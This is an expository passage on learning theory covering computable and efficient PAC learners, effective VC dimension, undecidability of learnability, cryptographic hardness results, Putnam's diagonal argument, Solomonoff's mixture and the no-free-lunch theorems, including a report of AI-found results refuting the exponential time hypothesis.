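These objections are convincing about the undecidability but leave the result about dimensions largely intact. PAC theory also lets learners be arbitrary functions, which is harmless for most classes because finite VC dimension guarantees that simple consistent learners work. In the more general EMX setting, the same convention can determine whether a class is learnable. Finding a single dimension for all learning problems would first require restricting the learners or the problems, and Taylor points out that nobody has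 proved that such restrictions would be enough. Requiring learners to be algorithms wouldn't remove every case of independence, because one can build a learning problem around a program whose halting cannot be settled in ZFC.

Taylor also considers restricting the domain to computable numbers, those whose digits some program can print. There are countably many of them, so one can list them and use the scheme for N, keeping the point that comes later on the list. This makes the problem learnable whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. But no program can produce a list of exactly the computable numbers, so the resulting learner is still a function that no computer can compute.

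## Learners that must be computable or fast

In the characterisation theorem for PAC learning, a learner can be any function from samples to hypotheses. Finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class is learnable if the learner must be a program. Requiring the program to be fast as well makes many more classes unlearnable, although nearly all proofs of this depend on unproven assumptions.

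### A class with no computable proper learner

*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan et al., 2020) introduced computable PAC learning, partly in response to the finding that EMX learnability can depend on the axioms of set theory. The learner must be a program that halts on every finite sample, and its hypothesis must be a program that labels any number given as input. The learner must meet the agnostic PAC criterion, but there is no limit on its running time.

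One of their classes encodes the halting problem. For each i, let H<sub>i</sub> be {2i, 2i + 1} if program i halts on input i, and {2i} if it doesn't. These sets are disjoint, so the class has VC dimension 1.

Suppose a program learned this class properly and needed m examples for ε = δ = 1/2. We could then test whether program i halts by giving the learner m copies of the example (2i, yes). This is the only sample it could receive if 2i had probability 1, so its hypothesis must contain 2i, and the only such set in the class is H<sub>i</sub>. Running the hypothesis on 2i + 1 would then show whether program i halts, but no program can decide that for every i.

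An improper learner avoids the problem. The class of all sets with at most two members has VC dimension 2, and a program can find a set in it that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. A learner for this larger class also learns every class inside it, including the sets H<sub>i</sub>. If learners need not be computable, every PAC learnable class has a proper learner.

### Which classes have computable learners

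Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, studied computable proper learners for which a program can compute a sufficient number of examples from ε and δ. A class has such a learner if and only if its VC dimension is finite and some program carries out ERM (picking a concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample).

An ERM program built from such a learner treats its sample of n examples as the whole population, giving each example probability 1/n. It computes how many draws the learner needs to come within less than 1/n of the best possible error. It then runs the learner on every possible sequence of that many draws and keeps the output with the fewest mistakes on the n examples. At least one output has an error within less than 1/n of the best, and since all these error rates are multiples of 1/n, its error must equal the best.

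One subclass of the running example C fails this test. It contains N, and it contains I<sub>n</sub> = {0, 1, ..., n} exactly when program n halts on its own index. The only segment that could fit both (n, yes) and (n + 1, no) is I<sub>n</sub>, so an ERM program could be used to decide whether I<sub>n</sub> is in the subclass, and thus whether program n halts. C itself has a simple ERM program that tries every cut-off that matters for the sample.

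Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, dropped Sterkenburg's extra condition. Without it, a class has a computable proper learner if and only if its VC dimension is finite and some program finds concepts in it whose error on the sample comes arbitrarily close to the minimum as the sample grows. They constructed a class that meets both requirements but has no ERM program. It consists of blocks of k numbers with one number left out, and some complete blocks, each marked by an extra number. No program can decide which complete blocks are in the class, but a learner can use a block with one number missing instead, which adds at most about 1/k to the error. The learner succeeds once it has enough examples, but no program can compute a number that is enough.

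For improper learners, Delle Rose and colleagues defined the effective VC dimension. It is the smallest k for which a program can take any k + 1 numbers and return a labelling of them that no concept in the class gives. For C, the program can label the smaller of two numbers "no" and the larger "yes", so the effective dimension is 1. It is also 1 for the sets H<sub>i</sub>, because the program can return "no, yes" for the pair 2i and 2i + 1, and "yes, yes" for every other pair.

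A class has a computable learner, proper or improper, if and only if its effective VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg proved that a computable learner implies a finite effective dimension. If a program learns the class from m examples, one can run it on samples from any 2m numbers under every labelling and find one on which it often does badly. No concept in the class can give that labelling. Delle Rose and colleagues later proved the converse by letting the learner search through finite sets that avoid the forbidden labellings. These sets can fit any sample at least as well as the original class does, and their VC dimension is at most k + 1, where k is the effective dimension of the original class.

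Some classes of VC dimension 1 have no computable learner. In Sterkenburg's example, K<sub>s</sub> is the set of programs that halt on their own index within s steps. These sets form a chain, as the initial segments do, but numbers join them in the order in which the programs halt. Suppose a program B could take any n numbers and output a labelling that no K<sub>s</sub> gives. By a standard theorem of computability, one can write n programs that each have access to the indexes of all n. Each runs B on those indexes and halts on its own index exactly when B labels it "yes". For large enough s, K<sub>s</sub> then gives the labelling that B ruled out, so no such B exists.

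This impossibility depends on requiring the learner to halt on every sample. If the labels always fit some K<sub>s</sub>, a program can test K<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>3</sub>, ... in order and output the first one that fits. With noisy labels, the search may never end. The sets H<sub>i</sub> have no computable proper learner even when the labels are correct, because no program can list them.

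Delle Rose and colleagues found a class of Littlestone dimension 1 that has no computable learner. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) extends the theory to domains such as the real numbers. It also constructs a class that is PAC learnable, but not by any computable proper learner whose required number of examples is also computable.

All these counterexamples depend on a numbering of programs, and hardly anyone would choose a class that way in practice. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* proves, under mild assumptions, that every natural class that is PAC learnable has a computable learner. "Natural" here excludes classes that depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs, formulas or proofs.

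Requiring the learner to be computable can also affect how many examples it needs when the class is very broad. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, considers the class of all computable ways of labelling examples. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the learner determines during learning when to stop drawing examples. A computable learner can learn this class, but no bound on the number of examples it needs holds for every distribution, even if the bound may depend on the target. Because the class is countable, a learner that need not be computable can have a bound that depends on the target but not on the distribution.

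### Deciding whether a class is learnable

Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no program can read a description of any class and decide whether the class is PAC learnable. A simple version of the argument assigns a class to each program P. The class contains the empty set and every finite set of numbers for which P is still running after m steps, where m is the set's largest member. A program can check whether any given finite set belongs by running P for m steps.

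- If P halts after 1,000 steps, the class consists of all subsets of {0, 1, ..., 999}. Its VC dimension is 1,000, so it is PAC learnable.
- If P never halts, the class contains every finite set. Its VC dimension is infinite, so it isn't PAC learnable.

A program that could tell which of these classes are learnable would solve the halting problem. Sterkenburg generalises this result using Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. The general result covers all classes whose members some program can list, given a fixed way of coding hypotheses as numbers. Under any definition of "learnable", no program can decide which of these classes are learnable, unless all of them are or none of them are. If the coded hypotheses are all intervals on the natural numbers, for example, every class has VC dimension at most 2, so a program that always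 answers "yes" is right about PAC learnability.

Undecidability in this sense concerns an infinite family of questions. For any single class, the answer is either "yes" or "no", so a program that always prints that answer is correct. By contrast, a single statement can be independent of a particular set of axioms, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

Undecidability and independence are connected, however. If the axioms of set theory (ZFC) could settle learnability for every class in an undecidable family, a program could decide the whole family by searching through all proofs for one that settled each class. This is impossible, so if ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic, the learnability of infinitely many classes in the family is independent of it. Caro also gives a specific class whose VC dimension is finite if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent,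 it cannot prove that this dimension is finite.

Requiring learners to be computable therefore doesn't eliminate independence, although Agarwal and colleagues had hoped it would rule out results like the one about EMX. It does change what kind of statement is independent. Whether P halts is a question about whole numbers, and Sterkenburg notes that most experts on the foundations of mathematics think such questions have true answers even when the axioms don't settle them. They disagree much more about whether the same holds for the continuum hypothesis, on which the EMX example depends.

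### Fast learners and secret codes

A fast learner must run in polynomial time, and its hypothesis must label new examples in polynomial time. The standard test case is the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. These circuits can carry out any computation that a fast program can perform on inputs of a fixed length.

Learning circuits doesn't require many examples. A circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs takes about 22,000 bits to describe, so by the counting bound for finite classes, about 150,000 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits them, since there are about 2<sup>22,000</sup> to try.

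If P = NP, meaning that fast programs can solve every problem whose solutions they can check, a fast program could find a consistent circuit for any sample. As Servedio explains, a proof that fast learners for circuits don't exist must therefore assume something at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Valiant noted in 1984 that cryptography supplies such an assumption. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each computed by a small circuit with a secret key, that no fast program can distinguish from random functions. A fast learner for circuits could predict a pseudorandom function at new inputs, but nothing can predict a random function, so testing the learner's predictions would distinguish the two. Such families exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. On that assumption, circuits have no fast learner even if the examples are uniformly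 distributed and the learner can ask membership queries.

Michael Kearns and Valiant gave a different argument based on public-key cryptography, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. In one version of the RSA system, the public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt x, the sender computes the remainder when x<sup>3</sup> is divided by N. With N = 5 × 11 = 55, the message 7 becomes 13, because 7<sup>3</sup> = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Someone who knows the two primes can work out that raising a coded message to the power 27 and taking the remainder again decrypts it.

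An eavesdropper can produce examples of decryption without knowing the primes. She encrypts random messages x, and each gives a pair of a coded message and its decryption, such as (13, 7). A fast learner for circuits could use these pairs to learn each binary digit of the decrypted message. If the error for each digit were small enough, the combined hypotheses would decrypt most messages. So if RSA is secure when N is large, circuits have no fast learner, whatever form its hypotheses take.

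Kearns and Valiant then extended the result to much simpler classes. Most of the work in decryption is raising the coded message to a high power, and the eavesdropper can do part of it in advance. The input can list 13, 13<sup>2</sup>, 13<sup>4</sup>, 13<sup>8</sup> and 13<sup>16</sup> instead of 13 alone. Divided by 55, these powers leave the remainders 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Because 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption only requires multiplying 31, 36, 4 and 13 and taking the remainder, which is 7. A circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically can do this multiplication, so even polynomial-size Boolean formulas have no fast learner if the cryptographic assumption holds.

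Under similar assumptions, finite automata are also hard to learn from random examples alone. Angluin's L* learns them quickly, but it can ask membership queries.

### Choosing a different form of output

A DNF formula is a list of rules joined by "or", in which each rule, called a term, joins attributes or their negations with "and". An example with three terms is "(a and b) or c or (d and e)". Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed that some classes of this kind are hard to learn only because of the form of the output. No fast learner for 3-term DNF formulas can always output a 3-term DNF formula, unless NP = RP. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomised programs can solve, where a program may sometimes miss a "yes" but never gives a false one.)

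The proof uses the problem of colouring the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Give each vertex an attribute, and turn the graph into labelled examples:

- For each vertex, a positive example has 0 for that vertex's attribute and 1 for all the others.
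- For each edge, a negative example has 0 for the attributes of its two endpoints and 1 for all the others.

If the graph has a valid colouring, each colour gives one term, which requires a 1 for every vertex that doesn't have that colour. The positive example for a red vertex satisfies the red term. The negative example for an edge satisfies no term, because for each colour at least one endpoint has a different colour.

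Conversely, if a 3-term formula fits all the examples, we can colour each vertex according to a term that its positive example satisfies. If the two endpoints of an edge had the same colour, their examples would satisfy the same term. That term couldn't mention either endpoint's attribute, since each attribute is 0 in one of the two examples and 1 in the other. The edge's negative example would then satisfy the term too, which contradicts the assumption that the formula fits.

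A fast proper learner, run on random draws from these examples with a small enough ε, would therefore find a valid colouring with high probability whenever one exists. But a fast improper learner exists. Any 3-term DNF formula can be rewritten as a 3-CNF formula, which joins clauses with "and", where each clause joins at most three conditions with "or". The example above becomes

(a or c or d) and (a or c or e) and (b or c or d) and (b or c or e).

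The learner treats every possible clause as a new attribute and removes any that a positive example does not satisfy. The extra freedom helps with the graph examples because the learner never has to find a colouring. For any graph, the formula that contains the clause "u or v" for every edge joining u and v fits all the examples.

Learning faster takes more data. For 100 attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, counting the 3-term DNF formulas shows that about 3,300 examples are enough if time doesn't matter. The fast learner uses 3-CNF formulas instead. These are built from about 1.3 million possible clauses, which raises the same bound to about 9 million examples.

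Looser restrictions on the output don't always help. Servedio reports that, unless NP = RP, no fast learner can learn 2-term DNF formulas to an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k using hypotheses with k terms, for any constant k. Agnostic learning is also much more demanding in computation than in examples. Unless P = NP, no fast program can always find a linear threshold function (a rule that checks whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold) that correctly classifies 51 percent of a data set, even when one exists that correctly classifies 99 percent of it.

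### Parities and statistical queries

A parity function labels a string of zeros and ones by whether it has an odd number of ones in a secret set of positions. Let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if position i is secret and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation in these unknowns, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 0 and 001 with label 1, the equations are s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> = 1, s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> = 0 and s<sub>3</sub> = 1. Their solution shows that the secret positions are the second and third. Solving such equations gives a fast proper PAC learner for parities.

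The method is sensitive to label noise because it adds equations together, which combines their errors. If each label is wrong with probability 10 percent, the sum of 20 equations is wrong with probability about 49.4 percent, so the sum is nearly useless. The fastest known algorithm for parities with random label noise takes time 2<sup>O(n/log n)</sup> for strings of length n, and researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

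Kearns introduced statistical queries to study which learning methods tolerate random label noise. The learner names a property of labelled examples, such as "the first digit equals the label", and receives an estimate of its probability, accurate to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. If a class has a fast learner of this kind, it also has a fast PAC learner that tolerates random label noise at any rate below one half. Most of the PAC algorithms in Servedio's survey can be rewritten to use statistical queries.

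Parities can't be learned quickly from statistical queries, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. So for any query, all but at most 1/(4τ<sup>2</sup>) parities have a correct answer within τ of one common value. An oracle can reply with that value and rule out only the exceptions. For strings of length 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 of about 10<sup>30</sup> parities, so a learner could need more than 10<sup>24</sup> queries.

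### What the hardness results assume

The table sorts the main results in Servedio's survey by what they assume.

| Assumption | Learning results that rest on it |
|---|---|
| None | Parities have no fast learner that uses only statistical queries |
| NP ≠ RP | 3-term DNF formulas, and DNF formulas in general, have no fast proper learner |
| One-way functions exist | Polynomial-size circuits have no fast learner, even with membership queries and uniformly distributed examples |
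| Inverting RSA, or a similar problem such as factoring, is hard | Boolean formulas and finite automata have no fast learner from random examples |
| Approximating the shortest vector in certain lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard | Intersections of n<sup>c</sup> half-spaces have no fast learner, for any constant c > 0 |
| Random k-SAT formulas are hard to refute | DNF formulas have no fast learner if the number of terms grows faster than log n |
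| The randomised exponential time hypothesis | Learners for s-term DNF formulas or decision trees of size s that output DNF formulas need more than roughly n<sup>log log s</sup> time |

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause of a 3-CNF formula. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c > 0. The randomised version also covers algorithms that toss coins.

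AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2<sup>O(n log log n/√log n)</sup> times a polynomial. The algorithm also counts satisfying assignments and works for clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis as well. The accompanying Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a different, deterministic algorithm, also with a Lean proof. Deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones, so the randomised version of ETH is false too.

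The lower bounds in the table's last row, including their extension to monotone formulas and trees, have therefore lost their basis. Servedio also cites a proof that decision trees have no fast proper learner, even with membership queries, if SAT (with no limit on clause length) is exponentially hard. That proof loses its basis if it needs a bound of the form 2<sup>cn</sup>, but not if a weaker one such as 2<sup>n<sup>0.9</sup></sup> is enough, because the new algorithms are still much slower than that. A lower bound may still be true even if the assumption used to prove it is false. In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based several hardness results on a strong assumption about random constraint problems, which other researchers soon refuted. Later work proved similar results from weaker assumptions that have not been refuted.

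The other rows are unaffected, because they only assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a running time such as 2<sup>√n</sup> is subexponential but still grows faster than any polynomial. The improvement over exponential time is also small at realistic sizes. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new exponent is still three quarters of n when n is 2<sup>64</sup>.

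A separate attack, discovered by AI and announced by Anthropic, weakened the lattice-based signature scheme HAWK in July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic estimated that the larger versions remain impractical to break, so it doesn't refute the lattice assumption in the table.

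### Learning DNF formulas

One of the oldest questions in the field is whether polynomial-size DNF formulas have a fast learner that may output any kind of hypothesis. Servedio's survey from late 2025 describes the question as unresolved. The fastest algorithm it reports takes about 2<sup>n<sup>1/3</sup></sup> time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Even for a constant number of terms k, the best running time is still n<sup>O(k)</sup>, as it was in 1984.

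The refutation of ETH doesn't settle whether DNF formulas are hard to learn. The main evidence that they are relies on the assumption that random k-SAT formulas are hard to refute, and an algorithm that takes more than polynomial time doesn't contradict that assumption.

The difficulty of learning DNF formulas also depends on the model. Under the uniform distribution, a random string satisfies a term with t conditions with probability only 2<sup>−t</sup>, so a learner can ignore long terms and run in time n<sup>O(log(n/ε))</sup>. If the learner can also ask membership queries, Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm learns DNF formulas in polynomial time. But when the distribution is arbitrary, proper learning can't be done in polynomial time even with membership queries, unless NP = RP.

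## Arguments that no universal learner exists

A universal learner is a single learner meant to succeed on every target in some very broad class, such as all computable sequences. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such learner can exist, and many readers have drawn the same conclusion from David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the conclusion depends on premises about what a learner is, which targets matter and what success requires, and universal learners do exist under other premises.

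### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Such a formula would amount to a predictor that sees the bits of an infinite sequence one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability that it will be 1. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

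1. A universal learner must eventually catch on to every computable sequence. From some point on, it must always give the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.
2. A learning machine must be computable, since otherwise it isn't a method that anyone could follow.
3. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.
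4. Therefore no learning machine is universal.

Step 3 is a theorem. The predictor is a program, so another program can build the sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far. The next bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule of succession. After n bits, k of which were 1, it predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

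| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/6 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, and Laplace's rule never detects the pattern. A better predictor keeps separate counts of what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. It soon learns the alternating sequence, but the same construction defeats it with 1, 1, 0 followed by endless repetitions of 1, 1, 0, 0.

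The argument resembles the proof that no computable learner identifies every total computable function in the limit. It doesn't affect Harrington's learner, whose hypotheses may contain finitely many errors.

One reply is that the first premise is too strong. Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which each bit depends on a fixed number of the bits just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example of a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions. Putnam answered that scientists could discover such a law, so an adequate method must be able to discover it too.

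A less arbitrary restriction is to limit the complexity of the sequence, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) shows that for every n some program learns to predict all sequences of complexity up to n. One such program is given the number of programs of length up to n that print forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of length up to n until that many of them have printed enough bits. It then predicts the next bit printed by the first of these that agrees with the data. Programs that stop printing or print the wrong sequence eventually drop out.

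A predictor that works on every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because each bit of the sequence can be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess.

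Legg and colleagues also prove that, for any consistent and sufficiently rich set of axioms, once n exceeds some threshold, the axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor handles all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor, but a predictor that handles all those sequences has no short description. They estimate that the threshold would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

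Putnam thought that his argument did not apply to scientific method. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that fits all the data. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. But the proposals come from outside the method, and no program can produce a list containing every computable hypothesis and nothing else. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian predictor can also take its hypotheses from outside, so Putnam's comparison does not show that science has an advantage over Carnap's formulas.

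### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Another reply is to drop the second premise. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous mathematical formulation in 1970. It is defined using a universal machine that reads an endless stream of random coin tosses as its program and prints bits as it goes. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. M can also be written as a weighted average of a very broad class of predictors, including all the computable ones, so it is called a universal mixture.

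Suppose a program of 100 bits prints the target sequence. The coin tosses begin with that program with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, so M(x) is at least 2<sup>−100</sup> for every initial part x of the sequence. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the mixture assigned to the successive bits of x. Each time the mixture assigns the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, this product falls by at least half. That can happen at most 100 times, so the mixture makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

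The guarantee extends to random sources. If a computable probability rule generates the bits, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. One can measure a predictor's loss on each bit as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most ln(1/w), where w is that predictor's weight in the mixture.

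A Bayesian learner has a much better guarantee if it averages over its hypotheses than if it picks one. Legg and colleagues compare bounds on total error when the hypotheses include the true source, which has initial weight w. The bound is ln(1/w) for a learner that averages and 21/w for one that uses only the most probable hypothesis at each step. If w is 2<sup>−100</sup>, these bounds are about 69 and 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

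No program can compute the mixture. A program can produce estimates that rise towards M(x) by running the machine on more inputs for longer, but it can't determine how close they are, because the machine may still print something on an input after printing nothing for a long time. Putnam's argument shows that no other method would work. If a program computed the mixture's predictions, there would be a computable sequence on which the mixture was wrong at every step. But the mixture makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence.

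A defender could reply that a predictor is computable enough if a program can approximate it from below. If all such predictors count as learning machines, the mixture predicts every sequence at least as well as any of them, up to a constant, and so would be the best possible learning machine.

Sterkenburg argues that this defence fails because predictions use the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise, so the estimate of their ratio can go up or down. No program can approximate these ratios from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by writing zeros until the program confirms that the mixture gives another 0 a probability above 1/2, then writing a 1 and going back to zeros. The confirmation must come eventually each time, since the sequence that continues with zeros forever is computable. The resulting sequence is also computable, but the mixture is wrong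 at every 1, which contradicts its guarantee.

The mixture's predictions are computable only in a weaker sense, in which a program can make successive guesses that converge to each probability. If predictors of this kind count as learning machines, Putnam's construction applies to them too, and for each one there is a sequence, computable in the same weak sense, that it never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard scale of increasingly weak kinds of computability. The mixture is therefore not the best possible learning machine under any of these definitions. Its guarantee for computable sequences still holds, but no machine can compute its predictions in the ordinary sense.

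### No free lunch on eight points

Wolpert's theorem, which he published in its best-known form in 1996, doesn't depend on computability. It covers every function from labelled examples to hypotheses. Suppose the domain consists of the numbers 0 to 7, and a learner has seen the labels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its hypothesis gives some labels to 5, 6 and 7, and there are eight possibilities for the true ones:

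| Mistakes on 5, 6 and 7 | Number of possible labellings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

For any hypothesis, one of the eight possible labellings of the three unseen points produces no mistakes, three produce one mistake, three produce two, and one produces three. The average is (0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/8 = 1.5 mistakes out of three, or an error of one half. This holds for each of the 32 ways to label the five seen points, so every learner's error on the unseen points averages one half over all 256 labellings of the domain.

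The theorem seems to undermine even common sense. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of two scientists with the same list of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, testing the algorithms on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. The other runs the same tests but chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the second scientist's predictions for unseen points are as good as the first's.

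To conclude that no learner is better than any other, one needs three premises:

- Only mistakes on unseen points count.
- Every labelling counts equally.
- A learner is a function of the data alone.

The first premise matters on a small domain. If all eight points count, a learner that remembers the five labels has an average error of 3/16, and one that reverses them has 13/16. On a very large domain, the seen points are usually a tiny share, so most of the debate concerns the other two premises.

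### Whether all labellings count equally

Giving every labelling the same weight means assuming that a separate coin toss decides each label, so the labels of 0 to 4 carry no information about those of 5, 6 and 7. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes this as a case where learning is impossible, so all learners do equally badly.

Other weightings give the learners different average errors. Suppose the target belongs to the running example C (the initial segments I<sub>n</sub> and N), and the labels of 0 to 4 are all "yes". Only four labellings of 5, 6 and 7 remain: "no, no, no", "yes, no, no", "yes, yes, no" and "yes, yes, yes". If these four are weighted equally, the hypothesis I<sub>5</sub> has an average error of one third on the unseen points, compared with two thirds for {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7}.

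In 1996 Wolpert defended the uniform weighting by arguing that, although a different weighting could favour either of two learners, the two are equal when averaged over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that this average treats all weightings as equally likely, which repeats the disputed premise. They also reject Wolpert's view that anyone who uses a particular algorithm bears the burden of proof. Someone who claims that all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the weighting behind the claim, and it isn't even clear what the probability of a learning problem would mean.

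By 2020 Wolpert was presenting the uniform weighting as a tool and denying that he advocated it. On this reading, the theorem shows that if one algorithm beats another on some set of targets, it must lose by a corresponding amount on the rest. Wolpert adds that the fact that the real world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. He is right. In the example from C, I<sub>5</sub> does better because we know which four labellings are possible, and knowing only that the eight aren't equally likely would not help.

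A weaker conclusion needs no weighting. For every learner that is a function of the data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the eight-point example, for any hypothesis a learner outputs, some labelling makes it wrong about 5, 6 and 7, and a learner that always outputs that labelling is right about all three. The shattering lower bound for PAC learning uses the same idea.

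Some learners can be better than others even if none is universal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results that the philosopher Gordon Belot proved in 2021. Under several definitions of success at prediction, for every computable predictor there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others, so no computable predictor is best under those definitions.

### Learners that take a class as well as data

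Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection concerns the third premise. They distinguish data-only algorithms, which need only data to produce a hypothesis, from model-dependent algorithms, which also need the user to supply a model, such as a concept class. ERM, which picks a concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample, is model-dependent because it needs a class to pick from. Bayesian methods similarly need a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability.

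A model-dependent algorithm can be judged by how well it uses the class it receives. For a finite class F and n independent examples, ERM's expected error is within √(ln |F|/(2n)) of the error of the best concept in F. With the 59,049 rules for recognising lions and 1,000 examples, that gap is at most 0.074. An algorithm that picks the concept with the most mistakes on the examples comes just as close to the error of the worst concept in F. Cross-validation over m algorithms, in its simplest form, comes within √(ln m/n) of the best one, and its opposite approaches the worst. ERM and cross-validation are therefore provably better than their opposites, relative to the class or the list of algorithms.

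ERM's guarantee of coming close to the best concept in a class is consistent with Wolpert's averages because even the best concept may be useless. For almost all labellings of a domain of a million points, 1,000 rules fixed in advance will all have errors between 49 and 51 percent. ERM still comes close to the best of them, but that rule is little better than guessing.

The user still has to justify the choice of class, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) agrees that no class has an absolute justification. David Hume's problem of induction has the same structure. Hume argued that all reasoning from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, and that one can't justify this assumption without circular reasoning. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that Hume had confused two claims. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they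 all need the same one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this doesn't answer the sceptic, because each local assumption needs support, which will rest on further assumptions. They conclude that no free lunch leaves Hume's problem of induction unsolved but makes it no worse for learning algorithms in particular. They also concede that their distinction is harder to apply to deep neural networks, where the method is difficult to separate from the model.

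### The argument from simplicity

A data-only learner could still do well in practice if the problems people care about had something in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, because real data are simple enough for a short program to reproduce. The length of the shortest such program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

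Labels chosen by coin tosses almost never have a short description. At most one string in 2<sup>k−1</sup> of a given length has a program at least k bits shorter than the string. A short classifier that predicted a data set's labels well would give a short description of them, so random labels almost never have such a classifier. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe can reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit per label to about 0.9 at best. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, in which learning fails on random labels because they are incompressible.

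They then tested real data and found the opposite. Trained neural networks could compress the labels of most of the tables and image collections they tried to well below the length expected for random labels. The networks also turned out to favour simplicity in general:

- Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for pictures, predicted labels well on data about subjects such as airline delays, which the researchers had rearranged as images with no meaningful spatial pattern.
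- The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. A simple sequence in this test was 0, 3, 8, 15, ..., which the formula (2 + i) × i generates.
- Even GPT-2 models with random parameters, which had seen no data, tended to produce repetitive strings.

People often cite the no free lunch theorems as a reason to choose a specialised learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a program can make this choice. They calculate that if a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best, then with 99 percent confidence that model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back examples.

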